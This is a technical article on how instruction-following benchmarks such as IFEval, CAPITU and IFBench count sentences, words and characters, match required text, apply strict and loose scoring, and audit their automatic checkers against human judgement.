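The simplest sentence splitter cuts the text after every full stop, question mark and exclamation mark. It fails on "Dr. Lee paid $3.5 million", where neither full stop ends the sentence.

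A sentence splitter can use a list of exceptions for full stops that don't end a sentence. The splitter in the IFEval code does not split at the full stop in "Mr.", "Mrs.", "Ms.", "Dr." and "St.", the decimal point between two digits, or the dot in endings such as ".com". "Prof." is not on the list, so the code splits "Prof. Lee arrived" into two sentences.

The Perl module *Lingua::EN::Sentence* ignores full stops after single letters so that it won't split "U.S.A." or a name with initials. According to its Debian documentation, it therefore misses the boundary in a text such as "the answer is X. It cannot easily be ...". This could matter for a benchmark with multiple-choice questions, where many sentences end in a single letter.

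To check its sentence limits, IFEval uses Punkt, a sentence splitter in the Python library Natural Language Toolkit (NLTK). Punkt learns the exceptions to the rule that a full stop ends a sentence from a large collection of ordinary text, without needing the sentence boundaries marked. A word is probably an abbreviation if it almost always has a full stop after it, is short, and contains other full stops, as "e.g." does. Punkt also learns which words often begin sentences and which pairs of words tend to occur on either side of a full stop that doesn't end a sentence.

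When Punkt splits a new text, it checks only punctuation followed by a space or another punctuation mark, so it ignores the decimal point in "3.5". If the word before a full stop is not a known abbreviation, Punkt normally ends the sentence there. After an abbreviation or an ellipsis, it continues the sentence unless the next word's capitalisation and its usual form in the training text suggest that a new one has begun. In NLTK's own example, Punkt does not split "Mr. Smith" or "Johann S. Bach", and it starts a new sentence at "i is a good variable name" despite the small "i".

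Punkt works well on edited prose, but chatbot answers often contain other material. An abbreviation that was rare in the training text, such as "Fig." in a technical answer, can produce an extra sentence. Punkt generally splits `"Stop!" she said.` after the exclamation mark, although most readers would count one sentence. It also tends to end a sentence after the number in "1. Apples", so a numbered list can add one extra sentence per item.

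Headings and bullet points without full stops have the opposite effect, because Punkt treats a newline like any other space. Take this short answer:

```
Packing list
- passport
- charger
- socks
Leave early. The train is full.
```

Punkt finds two sentences, and the first runs from "Packing" to "early". If the model puts a full stop after each of the three items, Punkt finds five. A reader would probably count two sentences and a list in both versions. A model can therefore pass or fail a four-sentence limit because of how it punctuates bullet points.

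A misplaced boundary can cause an error even when the total is right. CAPITU includes acrostics, in which the first letters of the sentences must spell a word such as AMOR. If the splitter joins a heading to the first sentence, the checker takes the first letter from the heading. On average, models passed 66.3% of the acrostic constraints. Claude models did especially badly on them and also gained a lot when the scoring tolerated extra lines and Markdown. Headings may partly explain the low acrostic scores, although acrostics are also hard to plan.

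COLLIE runs NLTK's sentence splitter separately on each paragraph of its source texts. A heading followed by a blank line is therefore kept separate from the text below it, but counts as a sentence. To get closer to a reader's count, a checker can discard headings first and treat each list item as its own unit. It then needs a rule for whether an item without a full stop is a sentence.

Even a small error rate matters for exact counts. If a splitter gets each boundary right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get every boundary right in only about 82% of 20-sentence responses (0.99 to the twentieth power). Splitting errors are much less likely to affect a check for "at least five sentences", unless the response has close to five.

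To measure the error rates of sentence splitters, the writing-software company Grammarly counted the sentences that each one got wrong in two collections of text with marked sentence boundaries. It considered these the most suitable collections it knew of, despite their deficiencies. A better sample for a benchmark would be a few hundred responses from the models under test, because they will contain headings, lists and emphasis in realistic proportions.

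IFEval's published tests don't check how its Punkt sentence counter handles abbreviations, headings or bullet points. Google Research's *instructions_util_test.py* tests the counter on strings such as "xx,x! xxxx. x(x)x?". The same file tests "U.S.A" and "Ph.D.", but only with the exception-based splitter, which IFEval doesn't use for sentence limits.

### Words

Many counting rules agree on "The cat sat on the mat." They disagree about hyphens, apostrophes, numbers and loose punctuation, as this sentence shows:

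"Dr. Lee's state-of-the-art scanner cost $3.5 million - don't drop it!"

A reader would probably count ten words. Splitting at whitespace gives 11 pieces, because the dash has a space on each side.

A *Treebank-style* tokeniser follows the conventions of a large collection of grammatically annotated text. It separates punctuation from words and splits contractions into grammatical parts, so "don't" becomes "do" and "n't". The result is 15 pieces, or 12 after the program discards the dollar sign, dash and exclamation mark.

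The last method, which IFEval uses for its word limits, looks for unbroken runs of letters and digits. It finds 16: "Dr", "Lee", "s", "state", "of", "the", "art", "scanner", "cost", "3", "5", "million", "don", "t", "drop" and "it". The choice of method changes the verdict on quite ordinary limits:

| Counting rule | Count | Exactly 10 words | At most 12 words | At least 15 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
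| A reader | 10 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Whitespace | 11 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Treebank-style, without punctuation | 12 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Treebank-style, with punctuation | 15 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Runs of letters and digits | 16 | Fail | Fail | Pass |

IFEval deliberately splits hyphenated words when it checks length. In one of its tests, the correct count for the sentence "Hyphenated-word has two word counts" is six. Its checker for words in capital letters instead uses NLTK's word tokeniser, which counts a hyphenated word as one, according to a comment in the code. "STATE-OF-THE-ART" is therefore four words under a length limit and one word under a limit on capitals.

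IFEval's rule makes minimum lengths easier to meet and maximum lengths harder. It counts a 400-word essay with 20 contractions, possessives or hyphenated pairs as about 420 words, so the essay fails "at most 400". A 385-word essay with the same number of these forms counts as about 405 words and passes "at least 400".

The distortion is larger in technical text. MathIF's problems use LaTeX for formulas, so three quarters is written as `\frac{3}{4}`. IFEval's rule counts this as three words, while whitespace splitting counts it as one. MathIF uses IFEval's word counter with limits between 128 and 1,024 words, so a solution full of formulas can reach a minimum with much less prose than an essay would need.

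A programmer may also treat a hyphenated name as one unit. GNU's *What to Count?*, a page from an introduction to programming in the Emacs editor, describes a counter that splits the function name "multiply-by-seven" into three words. The manual treats this as a mistake because the name is one symbol in the program. A word-counting rule that seems reasonable for essays can therefore be wrong for answers about code.

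WISE splits at whitespace, and LexInstructEval generally does the same for English. The COLLIE paper mentions word tokenisation without naming the tokeniser, so anyone who wants to reproduce its word counts has to look in the code. Their definitions compare as follows:

| Benchmark | Paragraph | Sentence | Word |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Three asterisks or two newlines, depending on the template | Punkt on the whole response | Runs of letters and digits for length limits, NLTK's tokeniser for capitals |
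| COLLIE | One or two newlines, depending on the source text | NLTK's splitter on each paragraph | Not specified in the paper |
| LexInstructEval | At least two newlines | Separate rules for each language | Usually whitespace in English |
| WISE | Not needed | Not needed | Whitespace |

Counts under these rules often differ by as much as the models' own errors. With the plainest wording in WISE, 11 models gave exactly the required number of words 49.5% of the time. Their average error was 0.71 words over all answers, or about 1.4 words over the answers that missed. GPT-5.5 passed a five-word constraint with "Gold's chemical symbol is Au." IFEval would count six words in that answer, because it splits "Gold's" in two.

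Whitespace splitting is probably the best starting point for English prose. It takes one line of code, users can check it by hand, and it keeps contractions and compounds whole. Ignoring pieces without a letter or digit removes dashes, bullet markers and hash signs, and reduces the count for the scanner sentence to ten.

Splitting on whitespace undercounts words when a dash has no spaces around it. For example, it treats "million—don't" as one word instead of two. The program can prevent this by replacing such dashes with spaces before it counts.

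### Characters

The scanner sentence has 69 characters including spaces, 59 without spaces, and 47 counting only letters. An instruction to write "at most 60 characters" could reasonably refer to any of these counts, unless the prompt specifies that spaces count, as COLLIE's does.

Accents and emoji make characters harder to define. Unicode, the standard that computers use for text in almost every writing system, gives each character a number called a *code point*. Some characters that look like one to a reader are made of several code points. An "é" can be one code point or an "e" followed by a separate accent, and the two look the same on screen.

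Python's standard length function counts code points, so "Résumé" has six characters if each accented letter is a single code point and eight if the accents are separate code points. An emoji of two parents and a child can consist of five code points, three for the people and two for invisible joining characters. A model's count can therefore differ from the checker's even if both are correct by their own definitions.

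IFEval's letter-frequency checker also counts code points, so it finds no "e" in the first form of "résumé" and two in the second. Its word counter treats a separate accent as a break between words, so it would count the second form as two words.

A checker can avoid most of these errors by converting all text to the same Unicode form and then counting *grapheme clusters*, the groups of code points that readers see as one character. According to R Documentation's *Count words, sentences, characters*, the functions in one R text-processing package already count accented characters in a way that makes sense to people. But the limit for a database field or a text message may be in code points or bytes, and the checker should use the same unit as the system that receives the text.

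### Languages without spaces or capital letters

Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words. The Chinese sentence 我喜欢猫，但是她喜欢狗。 ("I like cats, but she likes dogs.") has seven words by the usual dictionary divisions, but splitting on whitespace gives one. IFEval's rule gives two, because the comma interrupts the run of characters. A long Chinese essay can therefore fail a 100-word minimum or pass a 50-word maximum.

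A word counter that supports Unicode can still miscount text written without spaces between words. nhb-toolbox's *Count Words in String*, the documentation for a JavaScript function meant to work in many languages, includes an example in which the Japanese sentence これはテストです ("this is a test") is counted as one word.

A program can use a dictionary or a trained model to find the words, but these tools often disagree about compounds and grammatical endings. Ren and colleagues avoid the problem in the Chinese half of LexInstructEval by including a level for single characters. They wrote the 1,232 Chinese instructions separately from the 1,243 English ones to avoid translating English word limits. The Chinese sentence about cats and dogs has ten characters without punctuation and 12 with it, so the prompt still has to make clear whether punctuation counts.

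IFEval's word counter also fails in some languages that do use spaces. In Python, the pattern for letters and digits does not match the vowel signs of Hindi, which are separate code points. The counter splits the word हिन्दी ("Hindi") into three pieces. Arabic usually leaves short vowels unmarked, so كتب ("he wrote") counts as one word, but it counts as three when written with its vowel marks, as كَتَبَ. Splitting on whitespace gives one word in each case.

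Sentence splitters have similar problems. *Europarl v6 Preprocessing Tools* (Koehn and Schroeder) describes a splitter for translation data that relies on punctuation, capital letters and lists of abbreviations for each language. Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese have no capital letters, and Chinese and Japanese also use a different character for the full stop. IFEval loads Punkt's English model, which looks only for the Western full stop, question mark and exclamation mark, so it would treat ten ordinary Chinese sentences as one.

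These problems can arise even in a benchmark that wasn't designed to be multilingual. IFEval and MathIF both include constraints that require an answer in a particular language, and MathIF's list has 30 languages, including Japanese, Thai and Hindi. MathIF's table of conflicts prevents the program from combining a language constraint with one on capital letters, but would allow it to combine one with a word limit. The pairs and triples of constraints that Fu and colleagues selected don't include a language constraint with a word limit.

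Some prompts combine a required language with a ban on commas. The checker searches only for the Western comma, but Arabic, Chinese and Japanese have their own commas. An Arabic answer full of Arabic commas would therefore wrongly pass.

Closely related writing systems can also differ. Portuguese attaches some pronouns to verbs with a hyphen, so "tornou-se" ("became") counts as one word when text is split on whitespace and as two under IFEval's rule. CAPITU also has constraints on word endings, such as a maximum number of words ending in "-mente", the Portuguese equivalent of "-ly". A checker has to remove punctuation from each word before testing its ending, or it will miss "finalmente" when a comma follows it.

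Bonás and colleagues criticise benchmarks that translate English prompts, mainly because such prompts miss features of the target language. Translated benchmarks can also miscount words. A team that translates IFEval's prompts but keeps its counters will get usable word counts in Italian or Spanish, but not in Chinese or Hindi. Low scores in Chinese or Hindi could then be caused by the checker rather than the model.

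### Telling the model which unit to use

A prompt can remove much of this ambiguity in a sentence or two. The wording should describe what the program actually does:

| What to define | Wording for the prompt | Matching rule in the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Text covered | "The limit covers your whole reply, including any title." | Remove only the reasoning |
| Paragraph | "Leave one blank line between paragraphs. Do not use headings or lists." | Split at blank lines, ignoring stray spaces |
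| Sentence | "Write full sentences, without lists or abbreviations that end in a full stop." | Use a sentence splitter on each paragraph |
| Word | "Count a contraction or a hyphenated compound as one word." | Split at spaces and unspaced dashes, ignoring pieces without a letter or digit |
| Character | "Count spaces and punctuation." | Count grapheme clusters |
| Length in Chinese or Japanese | "Count characters, leaving out punctuation." | Count characters after removing punctuation and spaces |

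Some of these sentences add new constraints. A ban on headings makes paragraphs easier to count, but it also changes the task, and the benchmark needs a rule for whether a response with a heading fails. For a report or a set of instructions, where headings are useful, it would be better to allow them and not count them as paragraphs.

Longer instructions may also be harder for models to follow. Another WISE experiment tested nine models on three wordings of the same length requirement, using the same counting rule. The models gave the exact number of words 54.9% of the time with "Answer using exactly N words", 48.2% with "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words", and 36.7% with "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N".

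None of those prompts defined what counts as a word, so Zhan and colleagues' results don't show how a definition would affect compliance. They suggest putting the limit first, in a short sentence, and the definition in a separate sentence after it. A benchmark builder can test the effect by running a sample of prompts with and without the definition. If the definition lowers scores even on responses that every counting rule would judge the same way, the extra wording is making the task harder.

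## Deciding pass or fail: matching text, comparing counts and handling formatting

After splitting the response into words or other units, a checker must determine whether a word matches the one the prompt asked for, whether a count meets the limit, and whether extra formatting matters. The programmer has to choose the rules for these decisions because they are rarely specified in the prompt.

IFEval's code shows how it decides whether a response passes or fails. *Add files using upload-large-folder tool*, an upload to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, includes a copy of the checkers from lm_eval, a toolkit for running benchmarks. Google Research also published unit tests, which pair short texts with the expected verdicts.

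### Matching words

Suppose a prompt requires the word "art". IFEval looks for those three letters anywhere in the response and ignores case, so "start" satisfies the constraint. This is *substring matching*. *Whole-word matching* accepts "art" only if there is no other letter directly before or after it. A checker can also reduce every word to its dictionary form first, so that "running" and "ran" both count as "run". The three methods give these results for a prompt that requires "run":

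| Word in the response | Substring | Whole word | Dictionary form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| running | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| ran | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| prune | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Substring matching accepts many regular English endings, but it misses irregular forms and spelling changes, such as "studies" for "study". Matching dictionary forms requires a word list or a trained model, and these also make mistakes, since "saw" can be a tool or the past tense of "see". For an instruction such as "include the word 'run'", whole-word matching is closest to the literal wording. CommonGen allows inflected forms, so it requires matching by dictionary form.

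For forbidden words, IFEval matches whole words instead. One of Google Research's tests bans "gene" and "transform" from a text that contains "Generative Pre-trained Transformer", and the expected result is a pass. So "generative" counts as containing "gene" when the prompt requires "gene", but not when the prompt forbids it. Both rules make it easier for the model to pass. A ban on "transform" also allows "transforms", which a user might well object to.

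The instruction-following checker from the software company DataRobot matches both required and forbidden text as substrings. Its ban on "art" would therefore fail any response containing "start", while IFEval's would allow "start".

IFEval also treats each required keyword as a search pattern, in which a full stop stands for any character. If the keyword were "U.S.", the word "unsure" would satisfy it, because the pattern matches "unsu". A programmer can prevent this by making the search treat punctuation literally.

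### Matching a position

A checker that splits text at spaces has to remove attached punctuation before it compares a word at a given position, just as it does when checking word endings. Otherwise "math." at the end of a sentence won't match the "math" that a COLLIE prompt requires.

IFEval similarly ignores punctuation around the first word of a paragraph. In the unit tests, a paragraph that opens with `"Really?!` satisfies a requirement to start with "Really", and "Haha," satisfies "haha". The misspelling "Rea!lly" fails, but it would wrongly pass if the checker removed all punctuation from the word.

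Pyatkin and colleagues address the problem through the wording of some of their training constraints. One specifies the last word of each sentence "before punctuation". Another requires the response to start and end with the same word, and forbids anything after the last word, including punctuation. The first wording is better for ordinary prose because the second forces the model to leave out the final full stop.

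Some of IFEval's position checks are looser than their instructions. One template requires the response to end with an "exact phrase", but the unit tests accept "this is the end." in place of "This is the end." Another requires a postscript at the end of the response, but its checker accepts the marker anywhere, even in the middle of a line. According to a comment in the tests, the programmers relaxed this rule deliberately. The search ignores case and doesn't check what comes before the marker, so a sentence about a parcel sent by "U.P.S." counts as a postscript.

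### Comparing counts

COLLIE's table confuses "less than" with "at most", and IFEval has a similar problem. Zhou and colleagues' list of templates gives "at least", "around" and "at most" as the options for word and sentence limits, but the code accepts only "less than" and "at least" and stops with an error on anything else.

If someone rewords a prompt from "less than four sentences" to "at most four sentences" without changing the stored relation, the checker will fail a response of exactly four sentences.

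IFEval's code doesn't implement a tolerance for "around". A builder who wants an "around" constraint has to choose a range. With a tolerance of 10%, for example, "around 200 words" would mean 180 to 220 words. It is fairer to state that range in the prompt, because otherwise the prompt doesn't specify whether 215 words would pass.

IFBench states a tolerance in one constraint, which requires a given percentage of "trigram overlap" with a reference text, plus or minus 2%. A trigram is a sequence of three items, but the wording doesn't specify whether these are words or characters. It's also unclear whether the 2% means percentage points or a share of the target. With a target of 50%, the accepted range would be 48% to 52% in the first case and 49% to 51% in the second.

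The checker's comparison can also differ from a plain reading of the instruction. When an IFEval prompt says that a response "must have 3 sections", the checker accepts three or more, so a response with five sections passes. For bullet points, the prompt says "exactly" and the checker requires the exact number.

### Checking lists, titles and JSON

To count bullet points, IFEval counts the lines that start with a single asterisk or with a hyphen. It ignores numbered items and the round bullet character "•". The hyphen rule is very broad, as this response to a request for exactly three bullet points shows:

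```
Here are three rivers:

- Nile
- Danube
- Mekong

---

All three flood regularly.
```

The three hyphens near the end draw a horizontal line, but the checker counts them as a fourth bullet point and fails the response. It would also count a line that begins with a negative number or a word italicized with single asterisks.

Other structural checks use similar patterns:

- **Sections.** The checker looks for "Section" followed by a number in digits. "Section One" doesn't count, but "as Section 2 explains" does, even in the middle of a sentence.
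- **Highlights.** Any text between two asterisks on the same line counts as highlighted. The sum "2 * 3 * 4" therefore contains one highlight.
- **Placeholders.** The prompt asks for items such as "[address]", but anything in square brackets counts, including a reference such as "[1]".
- **Titles.** A title needs double angle brackets and some text between them, all on one line. It can be anywhere in the response, including the last line.
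- **Fixed answers.** The prompt asks the model to choose from options such as "My answer is no." The checker passes any response that contains one of them, so a response that contains both "My answer is yes." and "My answer is no." also passes.

These patterns are easy to read and mostly work on ordinary responses. They go wrong when the same characters have another use, so a builder should test them on answers that contain code, formulas and references.

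To check JSON, a program *parses* the output, meaning it tries to read the text according to JSON's rules. IFEval's checker removes code fences, but parsing still fails if there is a sentence before the fence, such as "Here is the JSON:", or a comma after the last item in a list, which most readers wouldn't notice.

Parsing a response as JSON proves only that its syntax is valid. Python's standard JSON parser accepts a single sentence in double quotation marks, because a string is valid JSON by itself. A benchmark that requires particular fields has to check for them separately.

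One of IFBench's constraints on CSV, a plain-text format for tables, gives five column names and requires seven rows, but doesn't specify whether the header row of column names counts toward the seven. A model that counts the header will write six rows of data, and a checker that doesn't count it will fail the response.

More complicated structures leave more room for bugs. *Add IFEval* (SandyYuan, 2026) proposed adding IFBench's checkers to another evaluation toolkit, and Cursor Bugbot, an automated code reviewer, found several errors in the submitted code. That code may differ from IFBench's original, but the errors show how such checkers can go wrong.

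One constraint requires bullet points marked with asterisks, each with at least one sub-bullet marked with a hyphen. The code splits the response at the asterisks and looks for a hyphen in each piece after the first. A response with no asterisks passes because there are no pieces to check. The code also accepts any hyphen, so a bullet point containing "state-of-the-art" counts as having a sub-bullet.

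Another constraint requires three sentences with the same number of characters and "all different words". The submitted code compares the lengths but never checks whether the words differ. A check for sentences followed by bullet points can fail a valid response if there is a blank line between two sentences.

The reviewer also found an instruction to copy the text between two *character* positions, but the code that checks the answer counts *words*, so a model that followed the instruction exactly would fail. Two versions of the instruction were probably mixed up, since Pyatkin and colleagues list a character version for training and a word version for the test.

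### Checks that depend on word lists and statistical models

Some constraints, unlike a word count, require knowledge of a language to check. To check that a response is in Spanish, for example, IFEval uses langdetect, a statistical program that compares the letter sequences in a text with those typical of each language.

The checker uses langdetect to find the single most likely language of the whole response. This allows for foreign names, as in a Spanish test sentence that mentions McDonald's. But a long Spanish answer with one English paragraph would probably also pass, even though the instruction includes the words "no other language is allowed". If langdetect finds nothing it can analyse, it raises an error and the checker returns pass, so a response made up only of digits, such as "1876", satisfies any language requirement.

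langdetect also uses random sampling. On a short or ambiguous text it can give different answers on different runs, unless the programmer fixes the starting point of the random numbers. IFEval's language checker doesn't do this, so one of the benchmark's "deterministic" checks is not fully deterministic.

IFBench depends more heavily on language resources. According to EvalScope's *IFBench*, a documentation page for an evaluation toolkit, running the benchmark requires packages called emoji, syllapy and spaCy. Syllapy counts syllables, and spaCy provides trained models that can label names and parts of speech. Several of the constraints that Pyatkin and colleagues list are hard to check without a resource of this kind:

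| Constraint | What a program could use | A possible error |
|---|---|---|
| At least N different person names | A list of names or a trained model | Counts the month in "in May", or misses a rare name |
| At least N pronouns | A word list or a trained model | Counts "that" in "that river" |
| At least N different coordinating conjunctions, such as "and" or "but" | A short word list | Counts "for" in "waited for the bus" |
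| Every Nth word in French | A dictionary or a language detector | Cannot tell whether "table" is French or English |
| Two statements for every question | A sentence splitter and the final punctuation | Counts the command "Sit down." as a statement |
| Alternating odd and even numbers of syllables | A pronunciation dictionary | Counts "fire" as one syllable when a reader hears two |

A word list always gives the same answer but, unlike a trained model, can't use context. The model's errors are harder to predict, though, and an update may change its results. Laboratories that want to compare scores should therefore use the same version of each resource.

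How much these errors matter depends on the comparison. If a response needs at least three pronouns and contains 40, a few mistakes won't change the verdict. A check on the ratio of statements to questions has no such margin. A response with six statements and three questions passes, but if the sentence splitter breaks one statement in two at an abbreviation, the count becomes seven to three and the response fails.

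The French constraint is also hard to check because a single word is often too little text for a language detector. A French dictionary would accept "question", "table" and "six", which are ordinary words in both languages, so the model could satisfy part of the constraint without switching languages.

### Strict and loose scoring

Zhou and colleagues report two scores. *Strict* scoring checks the response exactly as the model wrote it. *Loose* scoring reduces false fails by also checking several cleaned-up versions and passing the response if any version passes.

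There are three clean-up steps:

1. Remove Markdown emphasis, to allow for a required phrase in bold.
2. Remove the first line, to allow for an introduction such as "Sure, here it is:".
3. Remove the last line, to allow for a closing remark such as "Hope it helps."

The program can apply or skip each of the three steps, which gives eight versions of the text, including the original. In Google Research's scoring script, the first step deletes every asterisk but keeps underscores. Markdown also uses underscores for emphasis, so a required phrase italicized with them can fail under both methods.

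Suppose a prompt asks for a summary of at most 100 words. The model writes "Sure, here is your summary" on a line of its own, followed by two paragraphs of 60 and 38 words. The total is 103 words, so the response fails under strict scoring. The loose method checks these versions, each with and without asterisks:

| Version | Words | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 103 | Fail |
| Without the first line | 98 | Pass |
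| Without the last line | 65 | Pass |
| Without either | 60 | Pass |

The response passes under loose scoring, and many users would agree, because the summary has 98 words. Suppose instead that the first line is "The Nile floods every year," and that this sentence is part of the summary. The response still passes because the word counts are the same, but this is a false pass, since the summary has 103 words. Zhou and colleagues warn of such errors and treat loose scoring as a complement to strict scoring.

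More seriously, the table also shows that removing the last line can delete the whole summary, because the script splits the response at newline characters and a "line" can be an entire paragraph. If the model writes its five-word introduction and then a single 500-word paragraph, only the introduction remains, and the response passes the 100-word check.

However, loose scoring doesn't help if an introduction such as "Sure, here is your summary" is on the same line as a one-paragraph summary. Removing that line leaves nothing, and the script never passes an empty text. A response can therefore pass or fail depending on whether the model put a line break after the introduction.

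Loose scoring can't help a response reach a minimum word count, because removing text doesn't add words. It can help when a prompt bans commas and the only commas are in the first or last line. It also passes a response that consists of five bullet points when the prompt asks for exactly three, because removing the first and last lines leaves three.

The script also checks each constraint separately, so two constraints can pass on different versions of the same response. Suppose a prompt asks for a title and bans commas, and the response begins with the title "<<Rivers, Floods and Farms>>". The title check passes on the original. The comma check passes on the version without the first line, provided the rest of the response has no commas. The response gets credit for both constraints, although none of the eight versions satisfies both.

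In the 2023 results, loose scoring raised the share of prompts with every constraint satisfied by a few percentage points:

| Model | Strict | Loose | Difference | Extra prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.89% | 79.30% | 2.41 points | 13 |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.07% | 46.95% | 3.88 points | 21 |

Zhou and colleagues don't report how many of the extra passes were correct, though the 13 and 21 prompts involved were few enough to check by hand. The gap also depends on how a model tends to respond, as CAPITU's results for Claude and GPT-5 mini showed.

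The loose score is never lower than the strict score, because the original response is always one of the eight versions. A comment in the scoring script calls the loose result "an upper bound" for following instructions, but the model may have followed them more often than the loose score indicates. Both methods would wrongly reject the three rivers with the horizontal line and wrongly accept "start" for "art", so the true rate can be above the loose score or below the strict one.

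IFBench also reports both scores and uses much the same clean-up steps, but those steps are riskier for some of its constraints. One constraint requires the model to choose from a list of options and "not give any explanation". If the model writes "Yes" and explains its choice on the next line, removing the last line deletes the violation, and a checker that compares the remaining text with the options would pass the response.

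A builder can avoid most of these false passes with narrower clean-up steps. The program could remove emphasis only when searching for a required phrase, and remove the first line only if it matches a known introduction such as "Sure, here is". It should then check every constraint against the same cleaned text. This takes more programming than trying eight versions and will miss unusual introductions, but it won't delete part of the answer to meet a word limit.

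## Testing the checker against human judgement

Unit tests like the ones Google Research published for IFEval show whether a checker does what its programmers intended on texts they thought of in advance, but not how often it is wrong on real responses. To measure that, people have to read a sample of responses, judge for themselves whether each satisfies its constraint, and compare their judgements with the checker's.

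### How to run an audit

The sample should include both passes and failures. Teams may be tempted to reread only the failures when their own model has scored badly, but they will then find only errors that lowered the score.

When scores are high, a random sample contains too few fails. If models satisfy 95% of the constraints, 100 random verdicts will include only about five. It is better to sample passes and fails separately and record each group's share of the full results, so that the error rates can be weighted later. The sample should also cover every constraint type, since each is checked by its own code, and several models, since they format text differently.

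People labelling the responses should not see the checker's verdict, which could sway them in doubtful cases. They should go by a plain reading of the prompt, not the code, and they need an "unclear" option for prompts that allow both answers. Few people can count 180 words reliably by eye, so labellers can use a word counter, as long as they decide for themselves whether the title counts.

A second person should label part of the sample. If the two labellers often disagree about what an instruction means, the prompt needs to define it more clearly, because changing the checker's code won't resolve the disagreement.

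The team then traces each disagreement to its cause, which may be the code, the settings stored with the prompt, the prompt itself or a reader's mistake. After a repair, the team should rerun the checker on every saved response and read the verdicts that changed, because a fix that removes one false fail can easily create false passes elsewhere. The team can add the response that exposed the error to the unit tests. The repaired checker needs a new version number, since its scores are not comparable with the old ones.

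### CAPITU's audit

Bonás and colleagues audited 100 verdicts from CAPITU, their Portuguese benchmark. The sample included 47 fails and 53 passes from six of the 18 models they tested, across different constraint categories and difficulty levels. Each verdict concerned a single constraint, which one annotator judged without seeing the verdict.

The annotator agreed with the checker in 92 of 100 cases, including all 53 passes. The other eight were false fails.

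Five of the eight false fails involved bullet lists. The prompts asked only for a bulleted list, but the program that generated the prompts had also picked a random minimum number of items and stored it in the checker's settings. The checker therefore failed lists with fewer items than this minimum.

Two others came from a ban on first-person pronouns. In Portuguese, "nos" can mean "us" or "in the", as in "nos momentos" ("in the moments"). The checker's rule for telling them apart failed in these two cases. In the last case, the checker's word list lacked a connective that the response had used.

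The audit may have missed some false fails because it left out Claude Haiku 4.5. On 13 prompts that required a particular first word, this model put a heading before its text. One prompt required the response to begin with "Observando" ("observing"). Many readers would have accepted the model's response, whose heading began with that word, but the checker failed it because the heading's hash sign came first.

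Judging one constraint at a time can also hide conflicts between constraints. One CAPITU prompt requires exactly eight lines and an acrostic in which the first letters of the lines spell CÉU ("sky"), but a literal acrostic of a three-letter word has only three lines. Bonás and colleagues present this prompt as an example of a model's failure, which they blame on a heading. They also describe the acrostic checker as taking the first letter of each sentence, although the prompt specifies lines.

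### How checker errors change a score

Suppose a share *p* of responses really satisfy a constraint. Let *s* be the chance that the checker passes a response that satisfies it, and *f* the chance that it passes one that doesn't. Then:

```
observed score = p·s + (1 − p)·f
```

The first term counts the correct passes and the second the false passes.

In CAPITU's audit, the annotator accepted all 53 responses that the checker passed and eight that it failed, so *p* is 0.61. The checker passed 53 of those 61 responses, so *s* is about 0.87, and it passed none of the other 39, so *f* is 0. The formula gives 0.61 × 53/61 = 0.53. The checker's compliance rate was therefore 53%, compared with the annotator's 61%.

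CAPITU's published scores are probably less than eight points too low, because the audit deliberately included many failures. Fails made up 47% of the sample, but the six models failed only about 8% of the constraints in the main single-turn test. Of the 47 fails in the sample, 8 (17%) were wrong. If the same share of fails is wrong in the full results, the models' average score should rise by about 1.4 percentage points, from 92.0% to 93.4%, and *s* would be about 0.985 rather than 0.87.

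For most models, Bonás and colleagues estimate a similar gain of 1 to 2 points in the share of prompts with every constraint satisfied. Both estimates are rough. The sample had only 47 fails, so the true share of wrong fails could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Most of the errors also came from one constraint type, so the effect depends on how often that type appears.

Although none of the 53 sampled passes was false, several percent of all passes could still be false. If the rate were 5.5%, a random sample of 53 would contain no false passes about one time in 20. As a rule of thumb, when an audit finds no errors in *n* cases, the true error rate could be as high as 3/*n*, or about 6% here.

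Bonás and colleagues conclude that their scores are lower bounds on what the models can do. This would be right if there were no false passes, but the audit can't rule them out. If 5.5% of the passes were false, correcting them would lower the average score by about five points, which is more than the gain from correcting false fails. Because violations are so rare, it would also mean that the checker misses over 40% of them. To bring the upper limit for false passes down to 1%, an auditor would need to check about 300 passes and find no errors.

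### Faulty prompts in IFEval

Some faults are visible before any model has answered. Dong and colleagues found four kinds in IFEval through their own review and reports from other users:

| Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The code cannot check the constraint | The prompt requires the character "#" at least four times, but the checker accepts only the letters a to z | Let the checker count any character |
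| The stored setting contradicts the prompt | The prompt requires the letter "o" at least six times, but the setting says fewer than six | Rewrite the prompt to match the setting |
| The prompt contains a misprint | The prompt asks for a separator of "exactly 6 asterisk symbols" and then shows seven | Remove one asterisk |
| The constraints conflict | The model must repeat a sentence that contains commas, and must not use commas | Remove one of the constraints |

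Almost any answer of more than a few sentences contains six o's, so models that follow the prompt about the letter "o" will fail, while a very short answer that ignores it may pass. The conflicting constraints cannot all be met, so no model can get credit for the whole prompt.

Dong and colleagues describe the flawed prompts as "a small number" of the 541. Each prompt is worth about 0.18 percentage points, so if five of them were impossible, no model could score above 99.1%. The 95.9% they report for GPT-5 comes from the repaired version, so comparing it with scores on the original is slightly unfair.

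The researchers also automated part of this review. GPT-5 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, checked each prompt for mismatches with its settings and the code of its checking function. It caught 2,997 of 3,000 prompts in which the researchers had planted faults, though accidental faults may be harder to spot. On the original IFEval prompts, they report a precision of 90.0% and say that many of the flagged prompts were flawed or ambiguous. This review is cheap enough to run on every prompt before release, but it can't show how a checker handles an unexpected heading or abbreviation in a response.

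### Finding suspicious items from models' results

Another way to find faulty items is to look for ones on which stronger models do worse than weaker ones. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied this idea to seven benchmarks that have an answer key. Item response theory is a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question. Their version gives the chance that a model agrees with the answer key as:

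```
P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))
```

θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, so the chance of agreement moves from *c* for very weak models to *d* for very strong ones.

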